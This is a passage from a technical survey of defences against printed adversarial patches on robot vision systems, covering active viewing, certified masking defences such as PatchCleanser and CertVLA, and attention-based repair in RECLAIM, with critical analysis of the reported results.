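| Rein-EAD | 7.37% | 7.37% | 13.54% | 14.43% |

EAD and Rein-EAD also preserved accuracy on clean images, scoring 90.45% and 89.03%, compared with 88.86% for the undefended network. In the same test, accuracy fell to 80.55% with SAC and 85.85% with PatchZero. An active defence doesn't erase any of the image, so a false alarm only makes it take an extra view.

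Wu and colleagues gave the undefended network several views from random angles to separate the effect of moving from that of choosing where to move. This was enough against ordinary patches such as MIM, whose success rate for impersonation fell from 100% to 4.17%. But 3DAdv, which the attacker optimises over many angles, still succeeded on 76.77% of pairs. Replacing the simple combination of views with EAD's trained perception model, still with random movement, lowered that rate to 30.77%, and adding the learned policy lowered it to 11.34%. More of the improvement therefore came from how the system combines views than from how it chooses them.

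The camera could turn only about 20 degrees to either side and 14 degrees up or down. Yang and colleagues imposed these limits to stop the agent from "cheating" by turning until the patch was out of sight. This makes the result more impressive, because the patch stays in view throughout. A robot in practice could be allowed to turn away from the patch, however, and might do better with more room to move.

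Larger patches weaken the defence. When the patch covered 12% of the image instead of 8%, the success rate of the 3DAdv attack against Rein-EAD rose from 7.37% to 15.79% for impersonation and from 13.54% to 34.02% for dodging.

### Tests on cars and household objects

Object detection is closer to what a navigating robot does. In CARLA, Yang and colleagues put a patch on the side of a vehicle, covering a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box in the first view. The camera could move up to 60 degrees to either side. The table gives the average precision of the detector YOLOv5n. LGS is a filter that smooths highly detailed areas. SAC and PatchZero are again the versions trained on computed patches.

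| Defence | No patch | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.97 | 28.47 | 28.61 | 35.85 | 38.87 |
| LGS | 80.32 | 74.73 | 72.64 | 57.76 | 51.34 |
| PatchZero | 80.91 | 76.10 | 75.50 | 75.24 | 40.51 |
| SAC | 79.28 | 31.68 | 32.95 | 30.70 | 39.09 |
| Rein-EAD | 83.15 | 82.82 | 81.97 | 82.12 | 82.86 |

The clearest difference is in the AdvCaT column. This attack builds a camouflage-like mosaic from colours in the surroundings. The two removal methods have to recognise the patch before they can erase it, and they barely improved on no defence. Rein-EAD only has to recognise the car, and its score under AdvCaT was almost the same as with no patch.

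The test favours Rein-EAD in several ways. All 41 vehicle models appeared in both training and testing, although in different places, so the system never had to recognise an unfamiliar model. The attacks targeted the detector, and Yang and colleagues report no adaptive attack in CARLA. Rein-EAD also combined several views, while the other defences are designed for single images. PatchZero might also have done better with several views, at least against the noise-like patches it can find, but the comparison doesn't include such a test.

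Wu and colleagues' earlier CARLA test gave a more modest result. They put the patches on a billboard in 360 street scenes, separate from the objects to be detected, and trained EAD on images from EG3D instead of these streets. The attacks lowered the mean average precision of the detector, Mask R-CNN, from 46.6 to between 30.6 and 34.2. EAD raised it to between 39.3 and 39.5, recovering roughly half of the loss. LGS, the best of the other defences, reached 36.4 to 37.8. This test may predict a robot's performance in an unfamiliar building better than the test on known vehicles does, because the robot would also see new scenes full of different objects.

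The third set of tests used real household objects and other items that had been scanned in three dimensions.

The test used 1,192 objects in 176 classes. Each attempt used one object, with a patch covering a fifth of its bounding box from the front. Rein-EAD had only a small lead against attackers who ignored the defence. MeshAdv, an attack optimised over many angles, succeeded in 96.19% of attempts with no defence, 7.53% with PatchZero and 4.34% with Rein-EAD.

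Rein-EAD's lead over the other defences grew when attackers adapted to the defence they faced. Their success rate rose to 28.96% against Rein-EAD and to between 45.08% and 93.46% against the others, except JPEG compression, which gave no protection. Attacks on Rein-EAD succeeded this often even though the camera could move 90 degrees to either side, where it would hardly see a patch on the front.

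Extra views also can't reveal what the patch covers. Yang and colleagues describe a failure in which a patch hid the face of a green doll, and the system classified the doll as broccoli from every angle it tried.

### How strong the adaptive attacks were

An attacker who knows about Rein-EAD has to optimise a patch for views that depend on the patch itself, since the policy chooses each movement after seeing the patch. Yang and colleagues simplify the problem by averaging over uniformly random movements within the camera's range. The resulting patch has to work across that range, including at angles the real policy would never choose.

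On faces, the adaptive attack did worse against Rein-EAD than plain 3DAdv, which ignores the defence. It succeeded on 4.21% of pairs for impersonation and 8.16% for dodging, compared with 7.37% and 13.54% for plain 3DAdv. As with Ad-YOLO, this suggests that the optimiser missed stronger patches. Against EAD, however, the adaptive attack beat plain 3DAdv. Rein-EAD's better scores under the adaptive attack may therefore partly reflect that it is harder to attack with this method, rather than that it is more robust.

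Wu and colleagues also attacked EAD's full four-step sequence by computing gradients through the real policy. This was slightly less effective than averaging over random movements, which they attribute to unstable gradients. Yang and colleagues couldn't extend the attack to Rein-EAD's 16 steps.

Another attack is meant to keep the camera still, so that the system never gets a better view. For impersonation, it succeeded on 9.38% of pairs against EAD and 2.17% against Rein-EAD. But the formula in both papers adds the size of the movement to a quantity the attacker maximises, which would encourage movement. If the code has the same sign, these figures don't show how well the systems would withstand a patch that keeps the camera still.

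Lee and colleagues used a method that might work better. Their program lets the robot move under the influence of the unfinished texture, collects the resulting views, improves the texture for those views, and repeats. The attacker thus optimises for the places where the attacked robot goes, without tracing gradients through a long sequence. Neither EAD nor Rein-EAD has been tested against this kind of attack.

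### Patterns that work from every reachable view

Yuan and Zhang's operational envelope $\mathcal{E}$, the set of views from which a patch works, gives a simple way to state the limit of active defence. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of views that the robot can reach, moving can produce a view free of the attack only if

$$\mathcal{R} \not\subseteq \mathcal{E}.$$

The face tests show that combining views can help even when the patch affects all of them, but the task is then much harder.

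A robot in a home can reach fewer views than the simulated cameras could. It cannot get behind a sofa that stands against a wall, and a wheeled robot usually carries its camera at a fixed height. In CARLA, the camera could view a vehicle from any angle between 5 and 35 degrees above the horizontal. At a distance of five metres, going from the lowest angle to the highest means raising the camera by about 2.4 metres.

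Attackers can also enlarge $\mathcal{E}$. In *VIPA*, Han, Deng and Huang (2026) describe an attack that projects a pattern of light onto an object. They photograph the object from 18 positions under various projected patterns and build a simulator from the photographs. If the classifiers' confidence in the wrong label is too low in any simulated view, the optimiser strengthens the attack. Otherwise, it can make the pattern less visible. This rule works to eliminate the safe angles that an active defence looks for, a few of which can remain when an attack only maximises the average across views. Han, Deng and Huang tested the projected patterns on real objects from 20 randomly chosen positions. A projector is harder to hide in a room than a sticker, but the same rule could apply to printed patterns.

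A texture over a whole object has a similar advantage because it has no edge-on view. *Tex3D* (2026) reports that robots in simulated manipulation tasks failed in about 81% to 88% of runs across several digital variations, including changes of viewpoint. Covering part of the pattern doesn't reliably stop such an attack either. When Lee and colleagues hid 40% to 70% of their textured object from a physical robot arm, the arm still failed to reach its goal in 50% to 57% of trials. These robots reached for or handled objects, and none chose its views as a defence.

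### Moving to see and moving to arrive

Getting the best view of a suspicious object may take a navigating robot away from its goal. Rein-EAD's reward does not penalize distance or time. The camera arrives exactly where the policy sends it, with no furniture in the way, and a movement of any size counts as one step. A robot two metres from an object would have to drive about two metres to see it from 60 degrees further round. If the shortest path to the goal is 10 metres, one such detour lowers the SPL of a successful run from 1 to 0.83, and five lower it to 0.5.

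The detours could still be worthwhile. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a typical successful search for the patched television was about four times as long as necessary, so travelling a few extra metres to identify it early would have shortened the run. But the robot would need to know where to look, whereas in the tests on single objects the target is in front of the camera from the start. A patch that hides a television from a searching robot also removes the detection that would have prompted a closer look. A planner could instead inspect large obstacles that are unlabelled on the map, but it would make detours in every home, with or without a patch.

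Long searches are another difficulty. EAD was trained on sequences of at most four views, and Wu and colleagues found that its accuracy on clean faces rose over the first few views and declined after the fourth. In a search, a robot can take 500 steps and pass dozens of objects. It would have to keep a separate belief for each object and choose which views to include, and neither EAD nor Rein-EAD does this.

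Learned viewing policies can work indoors, at least without an attacker. *See, Act, Adapt* (ICML 2026) describes an agent that learns to move to viewpoints in indoor scenes where existing vision models make better predictions. It needs no new human labels, unlike Rein-EAD's reward, and leaves the vision models unchanged. A designer could combine such a policy with a navigation planner by rewarding both better predictions and progress towards the goal. The relative weight of the two rewards would determine how far the robot detours to check an object.

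Active defence is better suited to patches that imitate a target. When the detector reports a television, the robot can inspect that spot from another angle just before it signals that it has arrived. It would need to detour only for apparent targets, and each detour would be short because the robot is already close. From one metre away, moving 60 degrees around the target takes only about a metre of driving. If the detector no longer reports a television from the new angle, the robot can remove it from the map and continue searching. A patch that fools the detector from both positions would still deceive the robot.

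## Guarantees against any patch up to a given size

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the output, whatever its pattern or position. Testing can't establish this, because nobody can try every pattern an attacker might print. The proof also covers adaptive attacks within that size limit, even by attackers who know the model and the defence in full.

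The proof doesn't cover a larger patch or, in most designs, a second one. It applies to one image at a time, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of labelled test images on which the defence gives the right answer and the proof succeeds. No patch of the stated size can push accuracy on those test images below this figure, whereas the "provable" accuracy of Ad_YOLO+ depended on the patches tested.

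Most of this work concerns classifiers that give one label per photograph, and Wang and colleagues point out that it was not designed specifically for embodied systems. CertVLA, published in August 2026, comes closest to covering navigating robots, since it certifies the movements of a robot arm over a whole task.

### Limiting what a patch can touch

A convolutional image classifier computes a grid of local features and combines them into one answer. Each feature depends on a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. In the standard network ResNet-50, this region is 483 pixels wide, larger than the 224-pixel images the network usually receives, so even a small patch lies inside the receptive field of most features. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) found in *PatchGuard* that patches covering 3% of the image made ResNet-50 wrong on 99.9% of photographs from the 1,000-category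 ImageNet dataset.

PatchGuard uses networks with small receptive fields, 17 pixels wide in one version. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive field is $r$ pixels wide and neighbouring fields are $s$ pixels apart, the patch can affect at most

$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

features in each direction. A 32-pixel patch, about 2% of the image, can affect a block of 6 by 6 features if the fields are 8 pixels apart. The grid would then have about 26 by 26 features, and the attacker could not influence the rest.

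A simple average would still be unsafe, because a few extreme values can dominate it. For each possible label, PatchGuard finds the block with the most evidence for that label, discards it and adds up the rest. If an attacker inflates the evidence for "toaster" enough, PatchGuard discards the inflated block. Otherwise, it discards another block with at least as much evidence. Either way, the total for "toaster" can't exceed the evidence for it outside the patch.

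To certify an image, a program tries every position of the patch. At each one, it compares the highest total any wrong label could reach with the lowest total the correct label could fall to. If the correct label's total is still higher at every position, no patch of that size can change the answer.

PatchGuard runs its network only once per image, but the network processes regions only 17 pixels wide, so it misses most shapes. On ImageNet, PatchGuard classified 54.6% of clean images correctly, and its certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image was 26.0%.

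### Why two masks are enough

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides parts of the image instead of changing the network, so it works with any classifier. It slides a square mask across the image in steps small enough that at least one position hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the patch is $p$ pixels wide and the steps are $s$ pixels, the mask must be at least $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image, the default six positions in each direction give 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide and covering about 8% of the image.

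The classifier labels all 36 masked copies. If all the labels match, PatchCleanser returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If a copy keeps its label under every second mask, PatchCleanser returns that label. If none does, it returns the majority label from the first round.

The certificate rests on a condition that a program can check on the clean image $x$ with its correct label $y$:

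$$F(x \odot m_i \odot m_j) = y \quad \text{for every pair of masks } i, j.$$

Here $F$ is the classifier, and each $m$ is 0 inside the mask and 1 outside. The pairs include each mask combined with itself, which is the same as using that mask alone. If the classifier labels the image correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the stated size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label.

To see why, suppose the attacker adds a patch, and let A be a mask that hides it completely. Any copy that includes A is identical to the clean image with the same masks, so by the condition, the classifier labels it correctly.

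The attacker can't make all 36 copies agree on a wrong label, because the copy with mask A has the correct one. PatchCleanser also rejects any wrong minority label in the second round. One of the second masks is A, which hides the patch and brings back the correct label, so the second-round labels disagree.

In the remaining case, PatchCleanser returns the majority label. If that label were wrong, the copy with mask A would be in the minority. Mask A already hides the patch, so adding any second mask would leave that copy's correct label unchanged, and PatchCleanser would have returned it before considering the majority label. PatchCleanser therefore cannot return a wrong label in any of the three cases, whatever the patch looks like.

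On ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, more than twice PatchGuard's figure. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same classifier without a defence.

A robot can't check the condition because it has neither the clean image nor the correct label, so Xiang and colleagues don't claim to guarantee the answer on individual images outside a labelled test set. The 62.1% is an estimate of how often the guarantee would hold on similar photographs, which may not include a robot's view of a dim hallway.

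If the classifier gives all 36 copies of a live image the same label, the patch didn't cause that label, because one of the copies has the patch hidden. This guarantee is weaker because the label may still be wrong. CertVLA builds on this kind of runtime check.

### The cost of 36 masks

Each masked copy needs its own run of the classifier. PatchCleanser runs it 36 times per frame if the labels agree, and up to 35 more times for each copy whose label differs from the majority. Checking the certificate takes one run for every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself, which is $36 \times 37 / 2 = 666$ runs. A robot needs the 36 runs to act, while the 666 runs are done beforehand on labelled images to evaluate the defence.

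At RTNav's rate of about 15 frames a second, 36 runs per frame would require about 540 runs a second. Xiang and colleagues measured 672.4 milliseconds per image. A robot moving at half a metre per second travels 34 centimetres in that time. A version with fewer, larger masks took 78.8 milliseconds, but its certified accuracy was 44.3%. Unlike with APEX, extra graphics cards can shorten the delay, because they can share the work on a single image. Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some frames of a video, but a robot would then be unprotected in the other frames unless it ignored them.

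*PatchCURE* (2023) combines the two approaches. It can apply the masks to features partway through a network instead of to the image, so the earlier layers need to run only once.

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, so the number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than with its square. The masks are placed so that several, six in the main tests, hide any possible patch. If the masked copies disagree and exactly six share a label, CertMask returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. The paper reports 75.5% certified accuracy on ImageNet against patches covering 2% of the image.

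The saving is doubtful at these settings. The masks are 48 pixels wide and the patch is about 32, which leaves 16 pixels of slack. By the paper's own formula, sixfold coverage then takes

$$\left\lceil \frac{3 \cdot 224}{16} \right\rceil \times \left\lceil \frac{2 \cdot 224}{16} \right\rceil = 42 \times 28 = 1{,}176$$

masks, more than the 666 runs that PatchCleanser needs even for its certificate. Covering each patch only once would take 196.

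The guarantee also has a gap, because *CertMask* proves that enough masks hide the patch, but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. Suppose a patch turns nearly all the other copies to "toaster" but leaves one correct. Seven copies then have the correct label, so the "exactly six" rule doesn't apply, and CertMask returns "toaster". PatchCleanser's second round rules out this kind of failure. Until someone proves that CertMask does too, its 75.5% shouldn't count as a guarantee as strong as PatchCleanser's.

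### A patch grows as the robot approaches

Certificates state the patch size as a share of the image, but the attacker prints a patch of fixed physical size. For a patch facing the camera, the width in pixels is

$$w_{\text{px}} = \frac{f\,W}{Z},$$

where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, $W$ is the patch's real width and $Z$ is its distance. With a focal length of 500 pixels, a 20-centimetre patch is 50 pixels wide at two metres and 200 pixels wide at half a metre. Its area grows sixteenfold over that approach, from 0.8% to 13% of a 640 by 480 image.

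A guarantee for patches up to 2% of this image covers up to 6,144 pixels, or a square about 78 pixels wide. The patch reaches that size at $500 \times 0.2 / 78.4 \approx 1.3$ metres, and the guarantee does not cover closer views. The table gives this distance for each patch size in the PatchCleanser tests on ImageNet, which used masks adjusted to each size.

| Share of the image | Distance of a 20 cm patch | Certified accuracy |
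|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 m | 66.4% |
| 2% | 1.3 m | 62.1% |
| 3% | 1.0 m | 59.0% |
| 8% | 0.6 m | 46.1% |
| 25% | 0.4 m | 20.5% |

In the object-search contest that Chen and colleagues followed, the agent must stop within a metre of its target. At that distance, a patch on the part of the target nearest the robot fills more than 3% of the image. A defence certified for patches covering up to 2% of the image would therefore lose its guarantee just before the robot decides to stop.

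The loss matters most when a patch imitates a target, because the robot drives towards it and checks it at close range.

A designer could plan for the largest patch size from the start, but larger masks hide more of the room. To cover a 13% patch with 36 masks, each mask would have to hide about a fifth of the picture, and the certificate requires correct answers with two such masks at once. A robot with a depth camera could choose masks by distance, using large ones only when a surface is near. The designer would still have to assume a maximum physical patch size, which an attacker could exceed by printing a larger patch.

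The attacker can also print more than one patch. Xiang and colleagues extended their masks to handle two patches, each covering 1% of the image, and tested them on 500 ImageNet photographs. Certified accuracy was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. For a single 1% patch, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the attacker could choose any rectangle of that area instead of a square.

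### CertVLA's check on robot movements

When a model outputs labels, a program only has to check whether two answers are identical. A vision-language-action model outputs movements as lists of numbers, which change slightly whenever a mask hides part of the scene, even if there is no patch. CertVLA therefore needs a threshold for how much disagreement is normal.

Its designers first run the model without an attack and record how much each pair of masks changes the movement. For masks $i$ and $j$, they take a high value of this normal variation, the 95th percentile, as the scale $Q_{i,j}$. During a task, the model predicts a movement $A_i$ with mask $i$ alone and $A_{i,j}$ with both masks. In simplified notation, the score is

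$$z_{i,j} = \frac{\text{difference between } A_i \text{ and } A_{i,j}}{Q_{i,j}} .$$

CertVLA searches for a mask $i$ whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$ for every second mask $j$. If it finds one, the robot carries out $A_i$, which is computed from an image with only one mask, so more of the scene is visible than in the two-mask checks. If no mask passes, the robot uses a fallback and the run is no longer certified.

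The guarantee holds because one of the second masks, $j^*$, must hide the patch, so the attacker has no influence on $A_{i,j^*}$. Since $A_i$ passed the check, it differs from $A_{i,j^*}$ by no more than the tolerance. The robot's movement is therefore close to one that the model predicts with the patch hidden, even if mask $i$ leaves the patch visible.

This check doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and it works on the images the robot actually receives. It still works if the patch moves in the image between predictions. If every prediction in a run passes, the certificate covers the whole run.

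The threshold comes from complete runs without a patch. For each run, the designers calculate

$$\max_t\; \min_i\; \max_j\; z_{t,i,j},$$

the score of the best mask $i$, judged by its worst second mask $j$, at the worst moment $t$. They set the calibration level to 0.5. By the usual convention for this method, at least half of similar clean runs should then pass every check. A higher threshold would let more runs pass but would leave the attacker more room to change each movement.

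A certified run can still fail. The hidden patch may cover something the model needs, or the masks may hide the object the arm should pick up, and the movement would then be close to a wrong one. Deviations within the tolerance could also add up over a run if they are in the same direction. CertVLA guarantees success only by assuming that every run whose movements stay within the tolerance reaches its goal. A limited number of successful tests can't establish this assumption.

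### Results on robot arms

The CertVLA tests covered four control models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. The attacks used patches and the object textures from *Tex3D*. The table gives the share of runs in which the arm completed its task, averaged over four groups of tasks. "Certified" runs also passed the check at every prediction.

| Control model | Patch: success | Patch: certified | Texture: success | Texture: certified |
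|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94.00% | 82.50% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.00% | 94.00% | 78.00% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.50% | 61.75% | 84.00% | 62.50% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.50% | 94.50% | 88.50% |

CertVLA's certified rates measure something different from PatchCleanser's certified accuracy of 62.1%, which is a minimum over every possible patch. CertVLA's rates come from runs against particular attacks. Its proof covers any patch in a run that passes the check, but another patch might make more runs fail the check, and the proof doesn't limit how many.

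The rates are also surprisingly high, because this calibration should let only about half of similar runs pass. The calibration runs may have varied more than the test runs. If so, the threshold was looser than intended, and each certificate allows larger deviations.

Two of the models did worse on long tasks. With textured objects, OpenVLA succeeded in 37% of runs on the long tasks and OpenVLA-OFT in 40%, while both succeeded in at least 77% of runs in each of the other task groups. This is a poor sign for navigation, because a route through a building may take hundreds of steps, although the other two models did much better on the long tasks.

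In ten pick-and-place trials per condition on a physical arm, π0.5 succeeded nine times without a patch, four times with a patch, and six times with the patch and CertVLA. Only three of those six successes had a certificate. The difference between four and six successes could easily be chance, so the physical test provides little evidence that the defence helped.

The check takes a lot of computation. Some of the simulated tests used an 8 by 8 grid of masks. Even if the first mask is accepted, the control model must run 64 times, once with that mask alone and 63 times with a second mask added. Trying every mask alone and every pair takes $64 \times 65 / 2 = 2{,}080$ runs. One prediction can cover several movements, so the check can run less often. An arm at a table can wait for the next prediction, but a moving robot would have to stop or continue on an old one.

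CertVLA has the same difficulty as the classifiers: a patch looks larger as the camera approaches and can exceed the size limit. The certificate holds only if the patch stays within that limit at every prediction. The physical arm had one external camera and another on its wrist, and the wrist camera moves towards whatever the arm reaches for. Raising the limit lowered both the success rate and the certified rate.

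### Certified frames and certified routes

Guarantees for single frames cover a whole route only if they hold for every frame in which an error could change what the robot does. If each frame independently has a 99% chance of being certified, the chance that all 500 frames of a long search are certified is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The real chance would be higher because uncertified frames tend to cluster.

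A gap in the guarantee at a single step can leave the rest of the run unprotected, because one wrong movement leads to images that the earlier certificates don't cover. In *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) argue that, for agents in general, a failure of the guarantee at one step makes a bound on the total result either useless or impractical to calculate.

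Many errors on a route are harmless, however, so requiring every frame to be correct is also too strict. Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward of a whole run and allow individual actions to change. Their agent adds random noise to each observation before acting. If it succeeds with probability at least $p$ without an attack, then under attack the probability is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right),$$

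where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $B$ is the attacker's budget for the whole run. For example, if $p$ is 99% and the budget equals the noise strength, the agent still succeeds at least 91% of the time. The attacker can watch the run and save the budget for the moments that matter most.

The theorem suits faint changes to the camera feed but not patches, because its budget is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes in the run, and a patch makes large changes in every frame where it appears. One of Kumar and colleagues' tests was a single round of the video game Pong, which takes about 100 steps with images of 84 by 84 pixels. A patch covering 2% of each image and changing its pixels by half the brightness range would use a budget of about 59, on a scale where the full range is 1. If an agent won 99% of rounds without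 the patch, guaranteeing it even a 50% chance of winning with the patch would require noise with a standard deviation of about 25 times the full brightness range, which would make the images unusable for any agent. Kumar and colleagues also found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong.

Later certificates for total reward limit the attacker in similar ways. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) adds a limit on the number of changes, regardless of their size. This limit is the closest to a patch, but it applies to the agent's actions rather than to image pixels. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) also gives a lower bound on the expected total reward of an agent that adds noise to its observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends such bounds to agents that also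 avoid variable results, but it still limits the total size of the changes.

*Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes the closest of these tasks to navigation, in which an agent must avoid collisions. At each step, the agent picks the action with the highest guaranteed value, assuming the errors in its observations are bounded. This reduced collisions, but the guarantee applies to each choice separately and doesn't cover patches.

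CertVLA is therefore the only one of these methods that covers patches over a whole run, and it was tested on arms, not navigating robots. Navigation could be easier in one respect, because an object-search agent with six possible actions can check whether two predictions give exactly the same action, with no tolerance for small differences. The robot could also respond to a failed check by backing away. Moving from one metre to two metres from a 20-centimetre patch would shrink it from 3.3% of the image to 0.8%, which might bring it within the guarantee again. But an attacker who knew about this response could put a patch beside a doorway to make the check fail there and keep the robot out of the room.

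## Repairing the input and the internal signals of a robot's control model

Vision-language-action models have no separate object detector that a defender could retrain. To protect them, researchers have edited the image before it enters the network, changed signals inside the network, and retrained the part that processes the image. They tested these defences only on robot arms handling objects, mostly in simulation, and not on navigating robots. Unlike *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), these defences come with no proof of robustness, so the evidence for them is only as good as the attacks their designers tried.

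### How a patch captures the model's attention

These models divide the image into small squares and calculate how much each square counts towards the next output. In the usual form, the weight of square $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $k_i$ is a list of $d$ numbers describing square $i$, and $q$ is a same-length list representing the information relevant at that point. The weights, called attention, add up to 1, so if a patch produces squares that match $q$ very strongly, less attention is left for the gripper and the object it should pick up.

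Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, mapped how a patch shifts attention in OpenVLA. On clean images, the words of the instruction drew attention to the arm and the relevant objects. A square of random noise in the corner changed little, but an adversarial patch in the same place drew most of the attention.

That patch came from their own attack, EDPA, which targets the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns the image into lists of numbers. EDPA makes those numbers differ as much as possible from the ones for the clean image and disrupts their match with the instruction. The attacker needs only the encoder's parameters. Two older attacks, UADA and UPA, need the whole model. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced both in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in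 Robotics*. UADA pushes the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one, and UPA disrupts the direction in which the arm moves. A fourth attack, RFAS, comes from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) and produces a single patch meant to work across different models, tasks and viewpoints.

### One control step in RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the control model's attention to find the patch and choose a repair. The model is frozen, meaning its parameters never change. RECLAIM needs no examples of patches, but it needs access to the model's attention and action probabilities, the arm's joint angles, the camera's position, and some normal images to set its thresholds.

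Every 20 control steps, RECLAIM makes a full decision, which begins with a search for suspicious regions. For each square of the image, it keeps a running average of attention, $\mu_i$, and a measure of how much the attention varies, $\sigma_i$. The ratio $\mu_i/\sigma_i$ is high where attention is both strong and steady. After subtracting the lowest value in the image, RECLAIM has a score $Z_i$ for each square, which it reduces where the arm explains the attention:

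$$E_i = \frac{Z_i\, e^{-\gamma G_i}}{\sum_j Z_j}.$$

$G_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of square $i$ the arm and gripper occupy, calculated from the joint angles. Zhu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1, so a square that the arm fully occupies keeps about 37% of its score. RECLAIM then draws boxes around connected areas with high scores and keeps at most five.

Next it tries out repairs. It has nine, including blending the box with grey, blurring it, and filling it in from its edges. Five boxes and nine repairs give up to 45 edited images. RECLAIM runs the frozen model on them and measures how much attention each repair releases:

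$$r = \frac{m_0 - m}{m_0},$$

where $m_0$ is the box's share of attention before the repair and $m$ is its share afterwards. If the share falls from 30% to 6%, $r$ is 0.8.

Useful objects also attract the model's attention, so painting over the soup can that the arm should pick up would free up attention too. RECLAIM therefore accepts a repair only if a different type of repair to the same box leaves a similar pattern of attention over the rest of the image. This test may not separate patches from useful objects, since greying out a can and blurring it might also have similar effects on attention elsewhere.

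The repairs that pass receive a final score,

$$J = r + 0.3 \cdot \frac{\Delta H}{s + |\Delta H|}.$$

$\Delta H$ is the drop in the model's uncertainty about its next movement, and $s$ is a scale set from normal images. The second term lies between −0.3 and 0.3. This limit is sensible because a deceived model can be confident and wrong. RECLAIM applies the repair with the highest score, though the more disruptive repairs must first pass a final check. The frozen model then computes the movement from the repaired image. If no repair qualifies, the model receives the original image.

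After each full decision, RECLAIM applies the same repair to the same box in the image for 19 steps without searching again. If the arm moves into the box or the model's output becomes unusable, it stops editing until the next full decision. It also stores up to three recent boxes and their repairs for up to 120 steps and compares them with new candidates, so it can return to an earlier repair that still works. Averaged over all steps, a decision takes 548.9 milliseconds.

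### What RECLAIM restored

Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM with OpenVLA on 40 simulated tasks from LIBERO, ten each from the Spatial, Object, Goal and Long groups. For each attack, they ran every task six times, using two starting arrangements and three patch positions. The table gives the share of these 240 runs in which the arm completed its task. Without a patch or a defence, the arm succeeded 68.75% of the time.

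| Attack | No defence | RECLAIM |
|---|---|---|
| UADA | 0.00% | 52.92% |
| EDPA | 3.33% | 53.75% |
| RFAS | 0.00% | 54.58% |
| UPA | 8.75% | 38.33% |

The best result under UADA was on LIBERO-Object, where success rose from 0% to 70.0% (42 of 60 runs). UPA did the least damage to the undefended model but the most to the defended one. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this, but UPA's patch may attract less attention, which RECLAIM uses to find patches.

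According to the abstract, RECLAIM also "succeeds in at least one rollout on 95% of the evaluated tasks". A rollout is one run, so the arm succeeded at least once in six attempts on 38 of the 40 tasks. This is a much weaker measure than the success rate, because an arm with a 40% chance of success in each independent run would succeed at least once in six with probability $1 - 0.6^6$, or about 95%. The undefended arm with no patch scored only 85% on this measure because it had two attempts per task instead of six.

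Zhu and colleagues compared RECLAIM with PAD and APEX, two patch removers designed for photographs, in a closed loop. Under UADA, PAD reached 40.83% over all four groups. They ran APEX only on Object and Goal, where it reached 47.50%, compared with an average of about 59% for PAD and 67.5% for RECLAIM. APEX usually did better than PAD on photographs of people, so a ranking from photographs may not hold for a robot in motion.

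Relying on the attention map alone works poorly. When Zhu and colleagues greyed out every box it marked, without testing the repairs first, the success rate was only 7.08%. The rate was 37.50% when they always used the same grey blend and 47.92% when they always filled in from the edges.

RECLAIM does some harm when there is nothing to repair. With no patch, overall success barely changed, from 68.75% to 67.50%, but success on the long tasks fell from 50% to 30%. Each long-task figure comes from only 20 runs, so chance could explain the drop, but two larger tests suggest that it is real. Zhu and colleagues put a plain grey square in the image in one test and a copy of the patch with its pixels shuffled in the other, neither of which is an attack. In each test, RECLAIM lowered success by 25 percentage points over 60 runs of the long tasks.

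A second control model, NORA, gained little from RECLAIM. Under the UADA attack, its success rate was 37.08% without the defence and 40.12% with it. These figures fit 89 successes in 240 runs and 69 in 172, so Zhu and colleagues may have compared different sets of runs. Either way, a gain of three points could be due to chance.

The patch in these tests was also easier to handle than a printed one. It always covered background, so erasing it removed nothing the arm needed, and it stayed at the same pixels for the whole run, even when the scene changed.

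Zhu and colleagues report no adaptive attack; they computed the patches in advance and didn't optimise them against RECLAIM. An attacker who knew about RECLAIM couldn't expect a pattern to survive a solid grey fill, so they would do better to stop RECLAIM from choosing the right box. They could, for example, limit how much attention the patch draws, or place it next to the gripper, where RECLAIM discounts attention. Either constraint might weaken the attack, but nobody has measured the effect.

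### Suppressing one internal feature

Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, leave the image alone and change the network's internal signals. At each layer, the network represents its input as long lists of numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. Horiba and colleagues therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few recurring patterns:

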